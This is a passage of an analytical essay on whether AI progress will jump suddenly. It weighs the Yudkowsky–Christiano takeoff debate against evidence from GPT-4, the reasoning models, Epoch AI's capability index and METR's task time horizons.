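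When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. After n generations, the number of neutrons is kⁿ times the starting number. Adding uranium raises k smoothly, because each neutron has more chances to hit an atom before it escapes. The table starts with 1,000 neutrons.

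| Generations | k = 0.99 | k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
| 300 | 49 | 19,788 |
| 500 | 7 | 144,773 |
| 700 | 1 | 1,059,000 |

After 500 generations, a 2% difference in k produces a 22,000-fold difference in the number of neutrons, although the physical process is the same in both columns.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions, a figure called k, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately and k had been the same, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had calculated which layer of uranium would take the reactor past the threshold of k = 1, and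 he approached it by gradually withdrawing a rod that absorbed neutrons.

Fermi's success also suggests, in reply, that AI researchers might get a warning of sudden gains if they knew what to measure. A reactor with a steady source of neutrons and a k below 1 settles at a neutron level proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − k). The level is ten times higher at 0.99 than at 0.9, and another ten times higher at 0.999. The reciprocal of that level falls in a straight line to zero as k approaches 1, so someone who plotted it could predict the threshold before reaching it.

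Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows which change made the difference in human ancestors, or how close current AI is to a similar one. The missing piece might be better long-term memory, or a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new design and ten years of research. By their figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, models became about a thousand times larger between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That is roughly five fourfold increases, so not every fourfold increase is enough. Nuclear fission is a threshold effect found in nature, but the evidence that intelligence has a threshold still comes mainly from the human case.

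Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their main conclusion, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, doesn't depend on one. Their argument requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people, at whatever speed. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one could leave very little time to respond. Evidence for continuous progress could therefore count against their view of takeoff without refuting their reasons for thinking superintelligence deadly.

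### A new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would work like the brain, also expects a sudden takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he expects the jump to come from a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers enlarge or refine them.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which contains about 100 million broadly similar repeating units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome. With that one design, people have learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that language models make up for lacking it with enormous computing power and engineering.

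Byrnes thinks the new algorithm could reach human level after training on roughly one gaming graphics card. Once it was doing anything impressive, researchers might need between 0 and 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes expects it to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

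This would happen quickly even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks imitation also limits how far they can go beyond existing knowledge. The new algorithm would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would look unimpressive for a long time, and once it could match people, it would need little extra work to surpass them. Trends in language models would give no warning of this.

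Byrnes rejects the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He admits that breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as simple ideas that people could have had much earlier. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He says its proof might be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines, but he would still worry about what happened next even if they discovered the algorithm themselves.

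The short development time is harder to defend. A commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out that the core of modern language models is also simple enough to explain in about thirty pages, yet turning that core into current systems took many years of research. Byrnes responds to such objections by asking what would hold his algorithm back once it had begun to do impressive things. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models went through a long series of improvements partly because they depend on data and computing power, a dependence that a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share. Nobody can test this argument without a working example of the algorithm.

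A commenter on LessWrong also doubted the timing. The commenter argued that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm, so even if language models stall, there is no strong reason to expect a much better replacement within five or ten years. Byrnes tentatively guesses that AGI will arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025.

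## What each side predicted before 2023

Byrnes wrote in 2025, too late to forecast the record that began in 2023. The best source of earlier predictions is a series of online chats that Yudkowsky and Christiano held in the autumn of 2021, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later collected. Other researchers joined in, including Richard Ngo, Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast the arrival of AGI from comparisons with biological brains. Christiano was tired of hearing that events kept surprising people who shared his views, so he offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky chose.

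### How large single steps would be

Christiano made his sharpest claim on 24 September 2021. He said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea improved AI more than a fourfold increase in compute would. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have broken that limit. Christiano checked the original paper and found gains worth roughly 100 times as much compute for English-to-German translation and 10 times for English-to-French. He hadn't expected gains that large and counted them against his own view.

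But he thought such gains shrank as a field became crowded. He guessed that a small group's new idea in machine translation was already worth less than a factor of ten, and would be worth less than a factor of two on tasks that could transform the economy. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's, and thought AGI needed at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. Christiano thought larger versions of GPT-3, perhaps with a different training objective, would come to understand what was going on about as well as a rather dim person. Reasoning models seem to fit Christiano's description better, since developers made them by changing how they trained language models, without replacing the transformer.

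Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on what counted as a big insight. Christiano listed some possible design changes, and Yudkowsky labelled them large or small. Christiano observed that, by those labels, large changes were already arriving more than once a year. Yudkowsky answered that a large change in design usually brings only a small improvement. Counting inventions therefore couldn't distinguish their predictions. To do that, they would have had to measure what each invention was worth in compute, and Yudkowsky doubted that companies would publish the necessary data for their most expensive models.

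In November 2021 he said that a new result, if it held up, refuted Christiano's view of present-day AI. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. MuZero used 2,000 times as many frames, but it had apparently reached higher scores. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match its scores.

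Christiano guessed that the field had improved by factors of about four, two and four in successive years, which would make the apparent jump ordinary progress. DeepMind then published similar results, and it had apparently not tried hard to improve on this measure before. Yudkowsky conceded the point later that month. This was one small test, but Yudkowsky had chosen the example himself, and the apparent jump shrank 500-fold once someone compared the programs at equal scores.

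### How fast AI would pass human level

Yudkowsky's one general prediction about the years before AGI was that AIs would take less and less time to go from first managing a narrow task to surpassing the best people at it, as had happened from chess to Go. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, taking years, whereas chess and Go programs had taken decades to go from strong amateur to champion.

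These forecasts overlap, because a three-year passage would be slow by Christiano's standard but faster than the one in chess. A passage of a few weeks on a task that many companies were working on would have clearly supported Yudkowsky's view, while one as long as in chess would have counted against it.

He also expected scores on well-known benchmarks to usually stay on trend, partly because developers target them, while becoming a worse measure of real ability. He thought an invention as important as the transformer would occasionally push several trends upwards. A smooth chart for any one benchmark is therefore roughly what both men would have forecast, and only a large collection of charts could show whose view was more accurate.

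Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for a similar view held by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had predicted something like GPT-3. But GPT-3 hadn't persuaded Yudkowsky that developers could reach human level just by enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

Christiano and Shulman expected progress to speed up once AI did much of the research. Christiano imagined AI's output doubling about once a year for several years, then in six months, then in three. Shulman expected wild acceleration from this feedback, but he thought a huge leap in algorithms at the same moment would be an unlikely coincidence. A lasting change of slope is therefore consistent with their view, provided that AI or a surge of investment is driving it.

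### Investment, revenue and growth

The two sides disagreed more clearly about spending. In 2021 Christiano estimated yearly research spending at around $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and expected the total to reach trillions. He guessed that building AI capable of transforming the world would cost about $10 trillion, including chip factories and data centres. Yudkowsky said that his model seemed to almost rule out an AI industry on that scale.

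He also said that if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, observers should start to lean slightly towards Christiano. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. This is the largest likelihood ratio that either man offered for anything observable before the end, but nobody was likely to spend that much by 2025.

Christiano's smaller financial forecasts were easier to check, and some were poor. He thought that Codex, OpenAI's coding program, might quickly reach annual revenue of less than $10 million and then double each year. Even starting from $10 million in 2022, that gives only $80 million in 2025, and AI coding tools were earning far more by then. He also expected competitors to erode Nvidia's high profit margins on AI chips, but Nvidia kept both its margins and its lead. The Codex forecast was too low,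 but that alone doesn't mean revenue jumped. The Nvidia forecast matters more to his theory because it concerned how long a leader can stay ahead in a field that attracts heavy investment.

Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep growth near its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone. Cotra objected that large gains could come from chip design, manufacturing and shipping logistics, where there is less regulation and customers never deal with the AI.

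In early 2022, Yudkowsky listed three outcomes that he had named as likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. The list appears in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post by Christiano:

- fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends
- someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model

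Christiano accepted only the second of the three outcomes as his own forecast. He was happy to bet on it, but it would take the longest to check. He didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model before people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He suggested softer versions, and assumed that he gave training runs costing $1 billion a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did.

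An automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was another possible test of their views. Christiano gave a one in three chance that it would come before several years of 7% world economic growth. Yudkowsky gave a 40% chance that it would come before the end of the world if the end came within about five years, and 65% if the end took longer. The figures are roughly comparable because Yudkowsky expected no AI boom before the end. They imply that a proof before any such growth would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of between 1.2 and 2, though Christiano had said that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much.

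### Why they found so few bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought the world already fit his own theory. To forecast a particular number for the next few years, each would start from the existing trend, and Yudkowsky was usually content to accept good professional forecasters' estimates. For example, Christiano expected excellent real-time machine translation by 2024, in a market that earned little money, and Yudkowsky expected much the same.

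Cotra suggested choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would beat the trend implied by model size within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but he feared that if he pointed to a pattern of accelerating progress, Christiano would extrapolate it too, leaving them nothing to bet on.

Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions concerned the final phase, when an AI crosses some threshold and quickly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Nobody could collect on a bet that the world would end, so Christiano tried to write terms that would pay slightly earlier. Yudkowsky would win if world output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, because the payout would still come just before the end.

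Cotra explained why Christiano and Yudkowsky read the same history differently. In her account, Christiano thinks AI has already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight, perhaps with AlexNet, and is now in the long period of improvement that follows. Yudkowsky thinks the first flight is still to come, and that steady progress in today's systems is little help in predicting when it will happen or how powerful the first machine will be.

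Christiano objected that Yudkowsky couldn't say events had discredited his opponents while agreeing with them about everything observable. This is a good objection to any claim that events before 2021 had vindicated Yudkowsky, but it doesn't address his argument about the final phase. It also implies that someone who says almost anything might happen should lose a little credit each time an ordinary outcome occurs, because they gave that outcome less probability than someone who expected it.

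Suppose Christiano had given an ordinary result a 90% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 75%. One such result would favour Christiano by a ratio of only 1.2, but ten independent ones would favour him by about 6. The benchmarks of 2023–2025 are far from independent, because the same few models set the records on most of them. If ten ordinary results amount to only three independent ones, the ratio falls to about 1.7.

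### Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff

In 2018, Christiano gave a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, meaning one not preceded by a four-year doubling of world output. In early 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* again put the chance of a hard takeoff at about 30%. Christiano wrote that he might raise it to 50% if an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an increase that implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. This was the one question on which he and Yudkowsky had recorded clearly different odds.

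He later raised his estimate to 40–50% in a comment that seems to date from early 2023, just after the period this section covers but well before the Olympiad question was settled. The higher figure is weaker evidence that he expected a sudden jump than it appears, because almost all of it came from scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. In one such scenario, the economy grows by 80% over the four years before its first one-year doubling.

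His probability for very abrupt scenarios, in which AI seems to skip the stages in between, had kept falling and was below 10%. These scenarios made up less than a quarter of his total probability for fast takeoff, so he had moved towards Yudkowsky on economic timing but away from him on sudden leaps in ability. He thought a slow takeoff would be very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI transformed the world.

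### What each view led people to expect

The table separates two ideas that Yudkowsky combined. One is that jumps are frequent throughout AI's history, and the other is that progress looks smooth until AI crosses a late threshold. Entries marked "stated" summarise what someone said before 2023. Entries marked "reconstructed" follow from the general view, but nobody in these exchanges committed to them, so it should count for less when the record agrees with them.

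| Observation | Continuity | Frequent jumps | Smooth until a late threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large single steps | Rare in crowded fields, and shrinking as fields grow (stated, Christiano) | More gains as large as the transformer's (stated, Yudkowsky) | Few before the threshold, then a very large one (reconstructed) |
| Lasting slope changes | Likely once AI does much of the research (stated, Christiano and Shulman) | Likely after major inventions (reconstructed) | No firm expectation before the threshold (reconstructed) |
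| Long leads | Rare where investment is heavy (stated, Christiano) | Common after each jump (reconstructed) | Unnecessary before the threshold, possibly decisive after it (reconstructed) |
| Fast passage through the human range | Usually takes years (stated, Christiano) | Gets faster from one task to the next (stated, Yudkowsky) | Ordinary on narrow tests, very fast for general ability (reconstructed) |
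| Economic effects first | Yes, with output doubling over four years (stated, Christiano) | No firm expectation (reconstructed) | No, with growth near normal until the end (stated, Yudkowsky) |

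## Did general ability jump? GPT-4 and the reasoning models

Two releases looked to many people like sudden leaps. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT had introduced most users to its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The company released its first reasoning models in September 2024, then released the full o1 and announced results for o3 that December. Christiano expected single steps to be small in such a crowded field, while Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's, so the size of these two steps matters to their dispute.

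### How much better GPT-4 was

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and with the best earlier system on each test, which researchers had sometimes adapted to that test.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier system | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0 | 75.2 | 86.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
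| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 57.1 | 87.3 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense about everyday events) | 85.5 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 88.4 | 80.9 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by a wide margin on all five, but its lead over the best earlier systems was often much smaller. On HumanEval it scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 but only about one point higher than a method that used GPT-3.5 more cleverly. On DROP a specialised system still scored higher than GPT-4. The GSM8K score also slightly overstates GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI had included some of that test's practice problems in the training data. The improvement on MMLU is more convincing, since GPT-4 got 14% of answers wrong, compared with about 25% for the best earlier system.

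The exam results were just as uneven. On the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, GPT-3.5 scored in the 63rd percentile and GPT-4 in the 99th. In Advanced Placement calculus, the grade rose from the lowest possible to the second highest. Grades in GRE writing and both Advanced Placement English exams didn't change. Both models ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, though GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard practice problems and GPT-3.5 solved none.

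GPT-4's most famous result was on the US bar exam, where OpenAI placed it in the top 10% of candidates and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) objected that the comparison relied on February candidates, many of whom had already failed the exam in July. GPT-4 was at about the 69th percentile against July candidates (Tech Brew, 2024). Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile against first-time candidates, and at the 42nd on the essays. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

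Whichever percentile estimate is right, the raw score rose from 213 to 298 out of 400. Candidates' scores cluster in the middle, so a gain of about a fifth of the scale moved the model past most of them. The improvement therefore looks more abrupt in percentiles than in raw scores.

### What OpenAI predicted in advance

OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. Its first forecast concerned the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers fitted this formula to the smaller models:

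loss = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the compute used in training, b is a negative number, and c is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

Loss says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast part of HumanEval, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It found that the success rate on a set of problems roughly followed a power law:

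−(average logarithm of the success rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the left-hand side by the same proportion. In an invented example where all problems are equally hard, suppose one model succeeds 10% of the time with a thousandth of the final compute, and another succeeds 25% of the time with a hundredth. The formula then gives 43% for a model with a tenth of the compute and 61% for one with all of it. A forecaster who had seen only the two weakest models could have predicted the strongest one's much higher score.

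OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training finished. The forecasts were accurate for the group it published in detail and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected. The 15 excluded problems matter more for the takeoff debate, because when small models almost never solve a problem, researchers have no success rate to extrapolate and a sudden gain would be hardest to foresee.

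The report also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Performance had fallen as models got larger, and the trend pointed to a further decline, but GPT-4 did better. OpenAI published no advance forecasts for MMLU or the exams.

OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI roughly estimates the compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 68 times as much as GPT-3 used in 2020, with an uncertainty range of 26 to 142 times. A 68-fold increase over the 34 months between the two models is about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-3.5, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the gains in the table above with the extra compute that produced them.

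The successful forecasts are good evidence that ability was continuous relative to inputs, as Shah and colleagues assume in Google DeepMind's safety plan. However, OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, which weakens this evidence.

### The leaps by o1 and o3

Reasoning models produced more dramatic results on individual tests. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to the test's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison 2024). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. The lower-compute run cost about $17 a puzzle by Willison's figures,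 but Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* later put it at around $200. ARC Prize raised its estimate for the higher-compute run from about $3,000 to perhaps $30,000 a puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower. The Decoder reports that it got 41% or 53% on ARC-AGI, depending on how much compute it used, and was about 20 points ahead of o1. o1 was therefore an intermediate stage in the leap from GPT-4o to o3.

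Moderate gains in general ability also produce large gains in ARC-AGI scores. With the test's slope of 0.21, a rise from 5% to 53% requires a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the released o3 is 18 points above the first GPT-4o. The increase in ARC-AGI scores is therefore roughly what one would expect from the difference in general ability, although the agreement is partly circular because ARC-AGI is one of the tests in the index. The 18-point rise in general ability in eleven months is still surprising.

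### A change in the rate of progress

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope in the best ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet, and found that 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The data favoured the bent line over a single straight one by a factor of 5.7, after a penalty for its extra flexibility. On Kass and Raftery's scale, this is positive but not strong evidence.

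Because the two lines had to meet, this method couldn't detect a sudden jump in level. Epoch AI also hadn't compared the bent line with a smooth curve that steepens gradually. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed both problems by comparing eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks on unusual data.

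The simplest curve was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once. A third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, so the two groups could differ in level as well as slope. The remaining five curves steepened at various rates. The most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can pass close to almost any set of known points, so a good fit to past results is weak evidence that the curve is right. Epoch AI instead used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests each curve on results that weren't used to fit it. For the ECI, researchers first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later models. They then added the later models one at a time, in order of release, refitting the curves and making new predictions each time. They judged the curves mainly by their average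 error on predictions up to six months ahead. They also left out parts of the data to see whether the ranking changed, and tried four ways of selecting models.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the study found both a step in level and a change of slope. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the exact form of the acceleration remains unclear. The separate lines also had an unfair advantage, because Epoch AI divided the models this way after reasoning was known to matter. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

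WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of a jump or faster progress. Its rules allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not have shown up.

Ho and colleagues place o1-mini about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ability. The first half of that improvement took 18 months and the second took 11.

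### Whether reasoning models caused the change

Epoch AI's 90% interval for when the acceleration began runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the release of o1-preview. That makes it hard to credit reasoning models with the whole acceleration.

Part of this mismatch comes from the method, which forces the two trend lines to meet. If ability jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, this method would tend to date the change several months too early. Epoch AI's later analysis fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. When o1-preview appeared, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. The reasoning line rises 7.8 points a year faster, so if both lines are extended backwards, they cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024.

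But progress had also sped up among models without reasoning training. The best of them scored 126.5 in February 2024 and 137.6 a year later, a gain of 11 points. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for these models averages that gain with the year before it, when GPT-4 led and the top score hardly rose. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate reasoning from non-reasoning models, because developers adopted several related changes within a few months, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning. Some of the acceleration probably began before o1, and new training methods in general may have contributed as much to it as long written reasoning did.

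The speedup may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that sped up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Results on WeirdML, a programming benchmark, suggest that even in programming the gains depended on the conditions the models worked under.

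In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) doubt that the faster pace will last. They treat METR's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for the boost it gets from reasoning. In their fit, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024 and the reasoning boost was due to grow fastest in June 2026, after which progress would level off. They also prove that several S-curves multiplied together can look roughly exponential until the last one flattens. A smooth trend could therefore depend on a series of separate inventions and end if the next one didn't arrive. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's warning that a trend is only as reliable as the process behind it.

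The evidence for an actual slowdown is weaker. Ge and colleagues tested their model only on the data they had used to fit it, and it has more parameters than METR's exponential. They offer it as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. Their curve and METR's were due to diverge in about July 2026. The ECI has shown no sign of levelling off since then, though it measures something different. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 was about six points above the line that Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models released up to June.

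### The two steps in years of progress

The current index leaves out models from before 2023, so measuring GPT-4's step requires Epoch AI's older, extended data. There GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scores 125.8 a year later. At 8.3 points a year, the trend implied 126.9:

(125.8 − 126.9) ÷ 8.3 = −0.1 years

By this measure, GPT-4 was slightly below the trend and made no jump. The result is rough because the rate depends partly on GPT-4's own score and the earlier scores are very uncertain. Combining the top of GPT-4's 90% interval with the bottom of GPT-3.5's would give a jump of 2.4 years, but it is unlikely that both scores are that far off in opposite directions.

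Whether general ability jumped with the reasoning models depends mainly on which earlier rate of progress one uses. The table compares Epoch AI's scores for o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7) with four baselines. The first uses Epoch's fitted line for models without reasoning training, and the other three start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024.

| Source of the earlier rate | Points a year | Jump at o1-mini | Jump at o1 |
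|---|---|---|---|
| Line for models without reasoning training, 2023–2025 | 6.4 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Frontier before April 2024, including 2022 models | 8.3 | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |

In the first row, for example, the line gives 134.3 for o1's release date, so the jump was (142.7 − 134.3) ÷ 6.4, or 1.3 years. That line includes models released after o1, which no forecaster could have used at the time. The second row avoids this problem but starts with the long period when GPT-4 held the top score, and the resulting slow rate makes any later step look large. The last row relies on only four months of progress.

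A reasonable middle estimate is that o1 jumped about one year ahead of the trend, and it is the first model to depart clearly from it. Epoch AI's trend line gives a 90% range for the score of the next model without reasoning training. When o1-mini was released, that range was 127.3 to 137.7, and o1-mini scored within it. The top of the range had risen to 139.2 by o1's release, but o1 scored well above that.

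The largest figure in the table is little more than a third of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and a small fraction of its hundred-year one. The change in growth rate has closer historical parallels. Grace observes that a jump is often just the beginning of a new growth rate, as with the pyramids. Record temperatures for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new material appeared in 1987, and then by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times as fast. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, making growth about 2.4 times as fast. AI progress sped up by a similar factor to book production, but its initial jump was much smaller than the one in superconductors, which AI Impacts puts at 140 years.

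A step that is small when measured in years of progress can still be large relative to the resources behind it. Epoch AI lists no training compute for o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published enough detail for a rough estimate of how much compute reasoning training added. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by further training its earlier model V3. Epoch AI estimates that this added only about 18% to the compute used for V3. R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch AI index, 6.6 points above V3's 133.1.

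At the pace before April 2024, the frontier took about nine and a half months to gain that much. If compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, it more than tripled in that time, and training methods also improved. Reasoning training was therefore probably worth more than a threefold increase in compute. If better methods had produced half of the earlier progress, the figure rises to about elevenfold. Christiano had expected no single idea to be worth more than a fourfold increase, so R1 is evidence against his sharpest claim. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from reasoning training, because R1 writes out long reasoning and so uses far more compute than V3 each time it answers a question.

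## Agent benchmarks: longer tasks and working software

Tests such as MMLU and FrontierMath measure whether a model answers questions correctly. Agent benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a job in steps, running commands and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Their scores are closer to a measure of useful work. METR also converts these scores into hours of human labour, which gives a second check on whether ability jumped.

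### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. A program marks every task.

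METR then timed people on the same tasks. Its own staff did the shortest ones, and for most of the others it paid professionals with about five years' experience, with bonuses for finishing and for speed. People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. METR had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. It counted each RE-Bench problem as eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score people had reached after seven to nine hours.

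Each agent tried each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are values fitted to the model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve also gives an 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of almost exactly 1, which makes the odds of success h ÷ t. The model should therefore succeed on about a third of two-hour tasks and a ninth of eight-hour tasks.

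A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent with that horizon may have a much better or worse than 50% chance of success on a particular two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

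### A steady trend that became steeper

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019. The best horizon then doubled about every seven months until early 2025 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). Kwa and colleagues' first analysis covered only models from 2023 onwards, left out the shortest tasks, and gave a doubling time of 191 days. Models released in 2024 gave only 104 days, but METR had less confidence in this faster trend, which rested on very few models.

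Part of the improvement came from agents recovering better from mistakes. Of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 failed runs by o1.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every 212 days, sevenfold at 131 days and about 17-fold at 89 days. Some of the drop in doubling time came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, and GPT-5 scored 55% higher.

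| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

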